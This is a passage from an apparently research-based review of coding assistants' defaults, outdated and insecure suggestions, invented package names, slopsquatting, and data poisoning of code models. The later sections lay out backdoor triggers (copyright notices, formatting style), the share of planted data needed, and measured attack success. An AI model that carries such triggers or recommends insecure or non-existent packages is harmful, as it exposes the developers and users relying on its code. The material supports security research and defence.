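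Variable names and routine code for loading data or drawing charts also became more alike, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch attributes this to contestants specifying the algorithm and leaving the details to the assistant. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Submissions with more AI-like comments were more likely to use 42, even when Burtch compared submissions by the same person and accounted for differences between contests.

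### The case for popular tools

Favouring popular tools is often sound engineering. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that widely used, actively maintained libraries tend to lead to more reliable code and make collaboration easier. For example, a new team member is more likely to know Requests than an obscure alternative.

Assistants have more trouble with niche tools, which strengthens this argument. When Gu and colleagues compared approaches to more specialised applications, mainstream tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones often needed five to ten. A programmer who only wants a working application may therefore be better off with the mainstream tool, even if an expert would get more from the niche one.

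The argument for choosing a popular tool is weaker when the request states a requirement that the tool handles poorly. Python is a reasonable language for a first sketch of a trading platform, but someone who asks for low latency will probably have to rewrite the sketch in a faster language. Programmers can first ask the assistant to compare languages, then name the one they prefer when they request code.

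A choice that is sensible for each programmer can create a shared risk. If thousands of projects depend on the same library, a flaw in it affects all of them. An individual programmer has little reason to consider this.

### Does AI-written code reinforce the preference?

Assistants write code, people publish it, and developers may train the next models on it. This could make a popular tool even more dominant, depending on how assistants choose tools and whether people change their own habits.

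In the invented corpus described earlier, 90% of files use Requests, and we now assume that assistants write half of all new code. A model that samples in proportion to its training data also uses Requests 90% of the time, so the overall share stays the same on average. At a temperature of 0.5, the model uses Requests 98.8% of the time. The table shows the overall share if each new model learns only from the previous round's code.

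| What people do in their own code | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using Requests 90% of the time | 90% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Copy the previous round's overall share | 90% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 98.5% |

In the first row, the share of Requests can never exceed 95%, because people still write half of the code and use HTTPX in a tenth of what they write. Requests takes over completely only if people follow the assistants. The loop can also favour the less common tool. If post-training makes assistants use HTTPX 86% of the time, as in the earlier example, and people don't change, the share of Requests falls to 52% in the first round.

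There is good evidence that the supply of AI-written code is growing. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and commits that credit an agent as co-author. It estimated that 22–29% of projects had used an agent by 21 February 2026 and 32–38% by the end of May. A project can count after a single agent-assisted commit, so these figures don't measure the share of code written with agents. The method also misses some agent use, because users can turn the traces off. Commits made with agents were larger than those made by people alone.

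Published code is also changing in ways consistent with the feedback loop. *code-transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Python function names in snake_case, with underscores between words, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Other changes in programming practice could have contributed.

People still reject some of what agents write. In the study by Twist and Zhang, projects accepted 57% of the agents' pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 73% of the agents' pull requests overall. Inexperienced programmers may be less likely to question a default, and they also seem to use AI more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used it for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%.

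There is much less evidence for the last step, in which new models learn from this code. Agent-written code can easily enter a dataset like The Stack v3. A co-author credit is in the commit record, not the file, so it would be missing from the training data of a model trained on the file alone. Near-deduplication would not remove different programs that all import Requests.

These studies show that assistants have strong defaults and that more of their code is reaching GitHub. They do not yet show that training on this code has made those defaults stronger. None of them compared the library choices of a model trained on recent code that included agents' work with those of a model trained with that work removed.

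## Why do assistants repeat outdated, insecure or non-existent code?

Models that reproduce common patterns can also reproduce common mistakes. Even without an attacker, they may call a function that a library's developers have replaced, leave out a security check, or suggest installing a package that nobody has published.

### Outdated functions

When developers deprecate a function, they advise people to stop using it, usually name a replacement, and may remove it later. The developers of PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, have twice deprecated their function for solving least-squares problems, such as fitting a line to data points. They deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. A programmer who replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2020 therefore switched to a name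 that is now outdated too.

Public code still contains all three names because people rarely update old files. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that programmers eventually update only 22% of outdated calls. Suppose, for illustration, that public code contains 1,000 calls to a function when its developers deprecate it. Programmers promptly update 220 of them, then write 200 new calls a year with the new name. The old name would stay more common for almost three years, and a model trained in that time would have more examples of it than of the new one. Outdated copies of files, like those that Jahanshahi and Mockus found in The Stack v2, can also keep old calls in the training data.

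But models also use old names even when the new ones have become more common. Wang, Huang and colleagues searched public code for 145 pairs of old and new calls from eight Python libraries. They found 9,022 functions containing an old call and 19,103 containing a new one. They cut off each function just before the call and asked seven models to write the next line. The table shows how often four of the models chose the old call, among completions that used either the old or the new one.

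| Model | When the original code used the old call | When it used the new call | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350m | 78% | 9% | 25% |
| StarCoder2-3b | 79% | 17% | 34% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 87% | 12% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 18% | 37% |

The surrounding code matters most. One real function in the test, `matrix_solve_least_squares`, checks that the PyTorch version is at least 1.9 and then calls `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The version check strongly suggests the newer name, but the rest of the function would fit the older `torch.lstsq` about as well. The models used old PyTorch calls in roughly 50–70% of relevant completions, compared with less than 20% for NumPy. The researchers attribute this to PyTorch's developers moving many functions without changing much about how people use them, so the nearby code gives little indication of which name is current.

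An assistant working on an old project is therefore likely to keep writing old calls. That can be the right choice if the project still uses an old version of the library.

These models are now very old, and only 9–23% of their completions used either call. Later work suggests that the measured rate of outdated calls depends heavily on which examples researchers choose. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) reports that models used deprecated calls 22.7–63.0% of the time on the examples chosen for "unlearning", extra training meant to remove a habit. On a separate test set, the rates were already low before this training. Methods that only suppressed the old call often led models to write a wrong replacement, so a model can drop an outdated function without learning the current one.

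*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) uses hidden tests to check whether models can write Python for a specified library version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of only 48–51% for leading models on this benchmark.

Ashik and colleagues also tested whether putting the update in the prompt solves the problem. They used 270 changes to popular Python libraries and 11 older models, including GPT-4o-mini. Given a short description of the change, the models tried to use the updated function in 75% of their answers, and 43% of those answers ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. When models did not adopt the change, they used the old call in only 16% of cases and left out the required function in 42%. Outdated knowledge was therefore only part of the problem, and current models may well follow documentation better.

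### Old versions with known flaws

Assistants may also recommend an old release of a library. Programmers often write a version number next to a library's name in a project's files so that everyone installs the same release. The number stays there after newer releases come out, so the training data contains many examples of older releases and few of the latest one.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to solve 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and state the library versions. The models favoured releases from 9 to 31 months before their training cut-offs. Among the tasks where a model gave a version, 37–56% included at least one release with a publicly catalogued security flaw. In 72–91% of cases, the flaw was public before the model's cut-off. For example, one model chose version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library, which installs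 without any warning but has seven known flaws.

All ten models favoured the same small set of risky library releases, which suggests a common cause, probably the public code and discussion they all learned from. The study did not test this by changing the training data. The risk arises only when the assistant gives a version, because the installer normally fetches the newest compatible release if there is no version number. When the models had to list the libraries in a separate file, they gave versions for only 6–59% of them.

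### How often is the code insecure?

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues ran the first large test of GitHub Copilot's security during its 2021 preview. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), they gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs and got 1,689 usable completions, about 40% of them vulnerable. Because they designed the tasks so that a naive solution could contain a particular flaw, the result doesn't mean that 40% of Copilot's everyday suggestions were insecure.

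Models have improved since then. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 380,800 programs written by 32 models for 119 short tasks, first on ordinary inputs and then on an attack. They measured the share of programs that worked but failed the security test. Across the seven developers' newest flagship models, this share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's share fell by 17.5 percentage points since GPT-4o in 2024, although GPT-5 did slightly better than its successor.

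Larger tasks give worse results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Six agents wrote a missing function, a whole file or a large part of a repository, following instructions that never mentioned security. Their code worked in 74–91% of tasks, but the best agent, using Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25%. The researchers favoured difficult vulnerabilities, and each task covered code where a real project had already had a vulnerability. Like the 2021 figure, these results measure performance at risky points, not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure.

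### Does a shared flaw come from shared training data?

Nearly all the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested wrote a user's message into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker could send a message that adds a forged entry. Public code probably contains many examples of this mistake. But the insecure version is also the shortest program that does what the task asks, so models could produce it without having copied it.

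The library can also affect whether the code is secure. One task was to check the digital signature on a token, a small piece of data that a website might use to identify a user. Among programs that worked, 73% were insecure in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. The Python library returns an error unless the program specifies a signature algorithm, so almost all the Python programs specified one. Many programs in the other languages accepted algorithms they should have rejected.

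*Broken by Default* (2026) argues more directly that models inherit insecure code from their training data. C programs often calculate how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of items by their size. If the result is too big for the computer's number format, it wraps around to a small number and the program reserves too little memory. Models consistently failed to check for this, which the paper attributes to the many C programs online that lack the check. Explicit instructions to guard against the error had no measurable effect on these tasks, so a missing instruction does not explain the failures. This makes the paper's explanation more plausible, but only changing the training data can test it directly.

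### Experiments that change the training data

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) took 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns. It flagged 5% of the functions. The researchers then further trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, one on all the functions and the other without the flagged or syntactically broken ones.

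Both models then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The two models wrote correct code about equally often. This comparison is the best evidence here that flawed training code causes flawed suggestions, because the rest of the training was the same.

The experiment used Semgrep both to clean the data and to grade the output, so the second model may still have made mistakes that Semgrep can't detect. Most of the rules (582 of 686) concerned security, but the flagged problems also included poor maintainability and other faults. Both models had already learned from two trillion tokens of pretraining data, which could explain some of the remaining 2.16%. The study changed only the later training of one small model, so it can't show how much a current commercial assistant would improve with cleaner pretraining data.

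Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a similar experiment with a smaller model, CodeT5, and about 114,000 functions. For a database lookup, the model trained on all the data inserted the username directly into the query, which could let an attacker change the command. The model trained on cleaned data used a safer placeholder. This one difference is very weak evidence, because the test used only five prompts and most of the output was unusable.

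### Copying flaws from the current project

An assistant can also pick up a flaw from code it reads while working. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to write the same missing code. The tasks differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was, for example whether it checked the size of an input.

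The share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, agents wrote a new web application in a repository that already contained others. The share of results that were both correct and secure was only 3.4 points lower with insecure neighbouring applications than with none. The effect may have been smaller because the new application didn't depend on the others.

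Training can't explain these differences, because the same model with the same weights did both versions of each task. The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake, since when asked to review their vulnerable code for bugs, they identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it, while telling them to follow the project's style increased it.

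If a programmer accepts code in which an agent has repeated a flaw from the existing project, the project contains two examples of the flaw for the next agent to follow. If the project is public, both can also enter a future training set.

### Packages that don't exist

A model can also name a library that isn't in the package registry, a fault called package hallucination. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural cases from induced ones, in which the user's prompt already contains the false name. The rates below are for natural cases.

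The model writes a package name one token at a time, without checking a list of real packages. Models have suggested `react-codeshift`, for example, which combines the names of two real JavaScript tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. After writing `npm install react-code`, a model could continue with `mod`, which completes the real React tool's name, or with `shift`, which also often follows `code` in its training data. If the probabilities were, hypothetically, 80% for `mod` and 20% for `shift`, it would suggest `react-codeshift` one time in five.

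Spracklen and colleagues classed only 38% of the invented package names as blends of real ones, with 13% near-misspellings and about half complete inventions, according to Durnas's summary in *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article from the security company Aikido. Names can also come from another language's registry, as 8.7% of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript ones.

Some confusion arises because the name in a Python `import` line can differ from the name of the package. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but write `import PIL`. A model that learns `PIL` from code may wrongly use it in an install command.

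### How often do models invent packages?

The main early study is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025). *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated it with the same programming questions and newer models.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, from 2023 and 2024 | 5, from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Responses | 576,000 | 199,840 |
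| Invented share of package mentions | 5.2% on average for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones | 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Repetition across models | 81% of invented names came from only one model | All five models invented the same 104 names |

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62–6.10% and 127 shared names. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and corrected these figures. Many of the names counted as invented came from correct import lines for packages published under a different name, such as Pillow, which is imported as PIL.

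The one open model in the newer study, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, close to those of the commercial models. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average of 24.7% for Python across eight models, including some with 1.3 or 1.5 billion parameters. Programmers who run a small model on their own computer therefore face a larger risk than users of the main commercial assistants.

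Churilov tested the models without letting them search the web or the registry. The newest agents can look up a package before recommending it, so their rates may be lower. But the questions had been public since January 2025. If the models trained on them, the measured rates could be too low.

### Why repeated names are dangerous

If nobody has registered an invented name, the install command fails. But almost anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and the same command then downloads whatever that person has uploaded. An attacker can ask models for help with thousands of programming tasks (Churilov's whole set of responses cost about $1,160), collect the invented names that recur, and register them before other programmers get the same suggestions. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

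The attack is practical because models repeatedly invent the same package names. The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 different names. All five invented the same 104, which were less than 5% of the names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials, which use informal names for packages, or may apply the same naming conventions too broadly. By contrast, *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real conversations with chatbots, found that newer models mostly made one-off errors.

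Attackers can't register every shared name. Four of the 104 belong to a part of npm reserved for the Ember project, and PyPI also blocks some names.

A mistake by Churilov made it possible to test how quickly people register such names. An earlier, longer version of the list of shared names was public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. In about six months, people registered one of the 104 names that remained after the correction and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, about 1% of each group. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication. Churilov did not inspect what most of the new packages contained, and some may belong to researchers or defenders, but at least one contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

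### Documented cases

In the best-known case, according to Durnas, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed in early 2024 that models repeatedly suggested installing `huggingface-cli`. The tool is real, but it comes with a package called `huggingface_hub`. As an experiment, Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the false name, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories, so people could download the package without asking an AI model.

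Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the package name `react-codeshift` in January 2026. The name had first appeared on GitHub in a single commit containing 47 AI-written "skills", which are instructions that coding agents can load for particular tasks. By the time Eriksen found the name, it had spread to 237 repositories through forks, and someone had translated the instructions into Japanese. After he registered it, the package got a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts alone can't confirm it. An agent that reads a false package name in a skill can try to install it even if the agent's model would never have invented the name.

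Models can also invent skills. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) collected 5,669 invented skill names, 15% of which matched a real package on PyPI or npm. Names often recurred when the researchers repeated a prompt, and different models invented some of the same ones.

It is harder to show that someone registered a malicious package because models had invented its name. Durnas describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, whose name resembles the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February. Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended, and a person could also shorten the real name by mistake.

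A wrong package suggestion can also look valid because a package with that name already exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 823 package suggestions from coding models run on local computers, and its classifier flagged 179 as hallucinated. About half of those names were already on PyPI, including `pil` and `skimage`, which resemble the import names of Pillow and scikit-image. The classifier flagged these packages because their registry information looked suspicious, which doesn't show that they were malicious. One flagged name, `taskgraph`, belongs to a real Mozilla project.

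## How can planted training data change what a model suggests?

Data poisoning means planting material in a dataset so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. It exploits models' tendency to repeat common patterns, which also causes many accidental faults.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the data and someone else trains the model, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished model. Only data poisoning can work through files in a public GitHub repository, so the success rate in one type of experiment may be a poor estimate of the rate in the other.

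### What the attacker wants, can change and can't see

In most experiments on code models, the attacker wants the model to suggest an insecure pattern that could be exploited later. An attacker could also want to promote a library. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cloud company that makes a model suggest the company's libraries instead of its rivals'. Such code works and may be safe, so there would be no reason for a security scan to flag it.

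*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which affect everyone who uses the model, from targeted ones, which affect only a particular project or developer. A targeted attack is harder to notice because everyone else still gets normal suggestions. It depends on a trigger, a cue that activates the planted behaviour. Untargeted attacks can work without a trigger, and *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes one such attack by Cotroneo and colleagues.

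The attacker can write to places where model developers collect data, such as public repositories and shared datasets, but usually can't edit the programmer's files or prompts. The trigger therefore has to be something the programmer's code already contains, such as a copyright notice. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) assumes that the attacker can read the target's code or guess what is common in it, such as the company's name. In *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has more power and publishes a poisoned model for others to download.

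An attacker who only plants files can't see which files pass the developer's filters, how the developer trains the model, or what the model suggests to programmers. Even if the model learns the behaviour, a programmer still has to accept the suggestion, and the flaw has to be exploitable in the finished program. Attack success rates measure only how often the model makes the suggestion.

### Why the model can seem normal

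In the invented corpus from earlier, 900 files import Requests and 100 import HTTPX. Suppose someone wants a coding assistant to suggest HTTPX to programmers at one company, and adds 20 files that contain the company's copyright notice and import HTTPX. In the company's own public code, only two files with this notice import either library, and both import Requests.

A model that fits these counts perfectly gives HTTPX a probability of 20/22, or 91%, after the company's notice. Without the notice, the probability stays at 10%. If the same 20 files had no notice, they would raise HTTPX's share for everyone from 10% to only 11.8%. Planting files with the notice has a large effect because only two genuine files contain it.

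A standard coding test won't contain the company's notice, so the planted behaviour doesn't affect the model's score. The developer could test the model thoroughly without ever triggering it.

Real models don't keep a separate count for each context. They have to learn which feature of the planted examples matters, and ordinary data can help them do so. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, let a be the part of a behaviour that the model attributes to the task, and b the part it attributes to the trigger. If every example contains both, training requires only that

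a + b = 1.

If every planted example pairs the trigger with the same task, the model can link the behaviour to the task alone and never show it on other tasks. Let a be the task's contribution to the behaviour and b the trigger's, with a + b = 1. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the behaviour, require a = 0. Then b = 1, so the trigger alone produces the behaviour.

In one experiment, a model that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

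Clarke and colleagues did not test code, and their language models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. But a public code corpus contains many ordinary files for most common tasks, and these files could provide the same kind of contrast.

### A worked example: outdated encryption

AES, a standard encryption method, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. Programmers have to choose a mode, which determines how AES handles a series of blocks. In the old ECB mode, AES encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks give identical results. If two employees' salaries fill identical blocks in an encrypted file, someone without the key can see that they are paid the same. In CBC mode, AES first mixes each block with the previous encrypted one, which hides such repetition.

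Schuster and colleagues tested whether they could make a model suggest the encryption mode ECB. One of their targets was an open-source program that downloads music from the streaming service NetEase and encrypts its requests with AES. Where the program sets the mode, a code model based on GPT-2 originally gave CBC a probability of 92.9% and ECB 3.8%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on data aimed at this project, it gave ECB 100%, to the nearest tenth of a percent.

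In four files from other projects, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.6% to almost zero. The model had learned to suggest ECB, an insecure mode, for the target and to avoid it elsewhere. On a general test of code completion, the correct answer was among its top five suggestions 91.1% of the time, compared with 92.6% before training on the planted data. A programmer who accepted ECB might not notice a problem, because data encrypted this way still decrypts correctly.

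Besides this model poisoning, the researchers also planted files in a training corpus of 2,800 popular GitHub repositories and trained new models on it from scratch, except for some word representations borrowed from the original GPT-2. The planted files made up about 0.7% of the corpus by lines of code, estimated from the average size of a repository. The table shows how often the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was the insecure option after targeted attacks. Before the attacks, all of these figures were 3% or lower.

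| Insecure option | Fine-tuned by the attacker: target projects | Fine-tuned by the attacker: other projects | Planted in the corpus: target projects | Planted in the corpus: other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 60% | 0.2% | 55% | 23% |
| Outdated protocol for secure connections | 63% | 0.5% | 12% | 1% |
| Too few rounds of password hashing | 63% | 0.2% | 49% | 41% |

Planted files could be almost as effective as direct fine-tuning in the target projects, but the effect often spread to other projects, which would make the attack easier to discover. Models trained on the planted files lost no accuracy on the general test.

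The results also depended on the model. With Pythia, an older type of code completion model, planted files made the outdated protocol the top suggestion in 47% of the target projects' files but never made ECB the top suggestion. The tests were somewhat artificial because the researchers inserted the line to be completed at random places in real files.

These results are dated, because the GPT-2 model had little more than 100 million parameters and completed short pieces of code, whereas current assistants write whole programs.

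### Larger models, further trained

The later experiments on insecure suggestions used larger models, but all of them fine-tuned a model that already existed.

| Study | Models | Who fine-tuned the model in the scenario | Planted share of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters | A developer using public code | 0.2% in the main tests |
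| Rubel and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million to 6 billion parameters | A developer using public code | 0.2–2%, and 10% for one attack |
| Tran and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | The attacker | Half of the final dataset |

Aghakhani and colleagues planted 160 files among 80,000 Python files used for fine-tuning. They targeted four security weaknesses, including path traversal, which lets a website's visitor read files outside the permitted folder. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended insecure code. On the smaller model, attacks using openly insecure files succeeded for 42% of prompts on average. Attacks using two less conspicuous kinds of planted file succeeded for 41% and 20%. Before fine-tuning, the model produced such code for about 4% of prompts.

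This measure makes the attacks look more successful than they would be against many programmers, who see only one or a few suggestions. The attacks were slightly less successful on the larger model, at 35%, 35% and 19%.

The weakness that was hardest to plant also had the rarest code. Its insecure call appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories, while the call for path traversal, one of the easiest weaknesses to plant, appeared 504 times. This suggests that planting files works better for code the model has already learned than for unfamiliar code, although four weaknesses are too few to establish a rule.

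Poisoning had a small and inconsistent effect on general programming ability. After three passes through the data, the smaller poisoned models solved about 15% of 164 programming problems within 50 attempts, compared with 18% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. Among the larger models, the poisoned ones did slightly better, solving 34–35% compared with 32%.

### A general account from Karlsruhe

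Rubel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology describe attacks like these as having two parts: a trigger that already occurs in the code of the people the attacker wants to affect, and a rule the model learns that turns the trigger into an insecure suggestion. Earlier attacks, including those by Aghakhani and colleagues, are special cases in which the rule is very simple or absent.

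In principle, the more general version lets an attacker combine almost any trigger with almost any flaw. In the researchers' test, the trigger was a licence notice that appeared in 0.13% of the training files, and they planted 2% of the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of all suggestions that contained the intended flaw when the notice was present and, in brackets, the share for the same prompts without it.

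| Flaw | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 64% (7%) | 77% (7%) | 73% (6%) |
| ECB encryption | 57% (5%) | 69% (9%) | 13% (12%) |
| Unsafe loading of untrusted data | 41% (5%) | 14% (3%) | 12% (1%) |
| No proper check of a server's identity | 17% (5%) | 15% (4%) | 22% (11%) |
| Too few rounds of password hashing | 1% (1%) | 1% (1%) | 0% (1%) |
| Unsafe web page templates | 1% (1%) | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

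Only six of these 18 results passed the researchers' strict statistical test: all three for path traversal, two for ECB (the two smaller models), and one for unsafe loading (the smallest model). The 77% figure is therefore the best case. The same method had no useful effect on some other flaws.

Larger models were not consistently safer. The largest model resisted the ECB attack but not the path traversal attack. A simpler attack made the smallest model suggest too few rounds of password hashing 68% of the time, compared with 2% for the middle model and 19% for the largest. The researchers suspect that the larger models were less likely to split a number in the way this attack required.

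They also tried a trigger that could select different flaws after training. It worked well only in very short contexts, even when planted examples made up 10% of the data, and they saw no practical use for it in models of this size. None of the attacks noticeably reduced the models' scores on ordinary programming problems.

### When the trigger is coding style

Tran and colleagues used code formatting as a trigger, which many programmers can share, whereas a copyright notice identifies a company. Of the 100 top Python repositories on GitHub that the researchers examined, 68% require contributors to follow a particular style. The main trigger was the style of Yapf, a program that automatically arranges code according to fixed rules for spacing and line breaks. If an editor applies this style automatically, the trigger appears without anyone typing it.

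The researchers trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-Coder for five weaknesses. The version trained to neglect input checks produced vulnerable code for 94.9% of prompts in the trigger style and 3.2% of other prompts. Those prompts came from AI-written programs like those in its training data. On real code for similar tasks, the figures were 90.9% and 5.8%. On a random sample of real code, the figure with the trigger fell to 46.8%, partly because many ordinary functions offer little opportunity for this mistake.

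The attack was weaker for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider change a database command. In tests on relevant real code, the model produced vulnerable code for 35.3% of prompts with the trigger and 1.1% without it. The researchers used the program CodeQL both to select vulnerable training examples and to grade the results, so the success rates may partly reflect what CodeQL can recognise.

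Poisoning lowered the model's general performance. The original model solved 85.4% of the problems in one standard test, while the poisoned versions solved 74–83%. In another test, the score fell from 90.5% to 81–84%. Someone who compared a poisoned version with the original could notice the drop but might not identify its cause.

This experiment used a much larger model than the earlier ones, but the attacker had complete control over the fine-tuning. For each weakness, the final dataset contained between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, half poisoned and half harmless. The result shows that formatting can work as a trigger in a model someone downloads, but not that a few files on GitHub could teach Claude or GPT the same behaviour. That depends on how much planted data it takes to affect a real training run and whether the behaviour survives later training.

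Comparing success rates across these studies is also risky because success can be counted in different ways. A model that gives one insecure suggestion in every ten scores 100% by the main measure of Aghakhani and colleagues, but 10% if researchers count every suggestion. The rate also depends on what counts as a match. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that poisoned code often shares a structure rather than exact wording, so a narrow text search could miss some successes.

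### Can planted data promote a library?

The experiments above measured insecure code, not a preference between two sound libraries. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) comes closer, with an attack that pushed a code model towards outdated libraries or unverified new ones. The attack's success rate reached 75.8% in tests of this and one other unwanted coding behaviour. But a library with an unfamiliar name or version is easier for a programmer to question than a popular competitor.

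Planted preferences can also spread beyond the subject of the altered data. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied public datasets of worked reasoning, which developers use for post-training. The most popular one they list had 76,000 downloads a month. They altered the reasoning in some examples and fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the data. Altered chemistry examples, for instance, could lead a model to recommend a particular product when someone asked about online privacy.

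The attacks, whose goals included advertising and insecure code, succeeded more than 70% of the time on tasks absent from the training data. The models' scores on mathematics and science tests rose by 10–15%, probably because most of the reasoning was still useful. A developer who judged the dataset by those scores would have a reason to keep it.

These results make it plausible that someone could plant a preference for HTTPX over Requests, especially in a model fine-tuned on a small public dataset. They don't show that any library maker has done so. A commercial assistant's strong preference for one library is poor evidence of poisoning, because the library's popularity and the model's post-training can produce the same preference.

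### Code owners who alter their own code

Some researchers propose poisoning as protection for code owners who don't want others to train models on their work. An early method, CoProtector (2022), worked only if the owner altered the whole dataset, and most of its changes broke the code. In *Train in Vain* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues tried to make code worse for training but still usable by adding short statements that don't affect a program's results.

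They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100,000 Java functions and tested it on 164 programming problems.

| Model | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31% |
| Fine-tuned on clean code | 38% |
| Fine-tuned with 10% of the functions altered | 20% |

Training on the altered collection gave worse results than not training at all. A 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama also did worse after training on altered code, solving 23% of the problems, compared with 31% after training on clean code.

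The added statements are harmless in the original programs, but the model learns to write similar ones where they don't belong. In one set of results, 415 of the 435 generated programs that contained a typical added pattern failed their tests. When the researchers put the same statements in parts of the code that never run, fine-tuning worked as well as it did on clean code. This may be because the model learned to write the inactive section along with its contents, so mistakes inside it rarely mattered.

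The changes had little effect on people who only want to run the software. The researchers altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and the library still passed all 57,764 of its tests. In a separate set of programs, running time rose by about 2%.

The argument for planting altered code is that owners have few other effective ways to object to unauthorised training. Lawsuits are slow, and opting out of The Stack doesn't remove copies in other people's repositories. Altered code discourages unauthorised training in advance, and the owner can still give a clean version to anyone with permission. If the owner announces the changes, a model developer may leave the code out, which is what the owner wanted.

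But the method may harm people who did nothing wrong. Programmers who use the resulting model get worse code, even if they had no say in how the developer trained it. Contributors to the altered project have to read and maintain statements that serve no purpose. Many open-source licences also allow broad reuse, so a researcher may reasonably think that training is permitted. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the technique could sabotage legitimate training. They recommend disclosing it clearly and advise against using it by default in collaborative open-source projects.

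The evidence that it works is also limited to fine-tuning on Java code. The researchers did not test pretraining from scratch or reinforcement learning. About a fifth of the Java functions they examined had no suitable place for an added statement.

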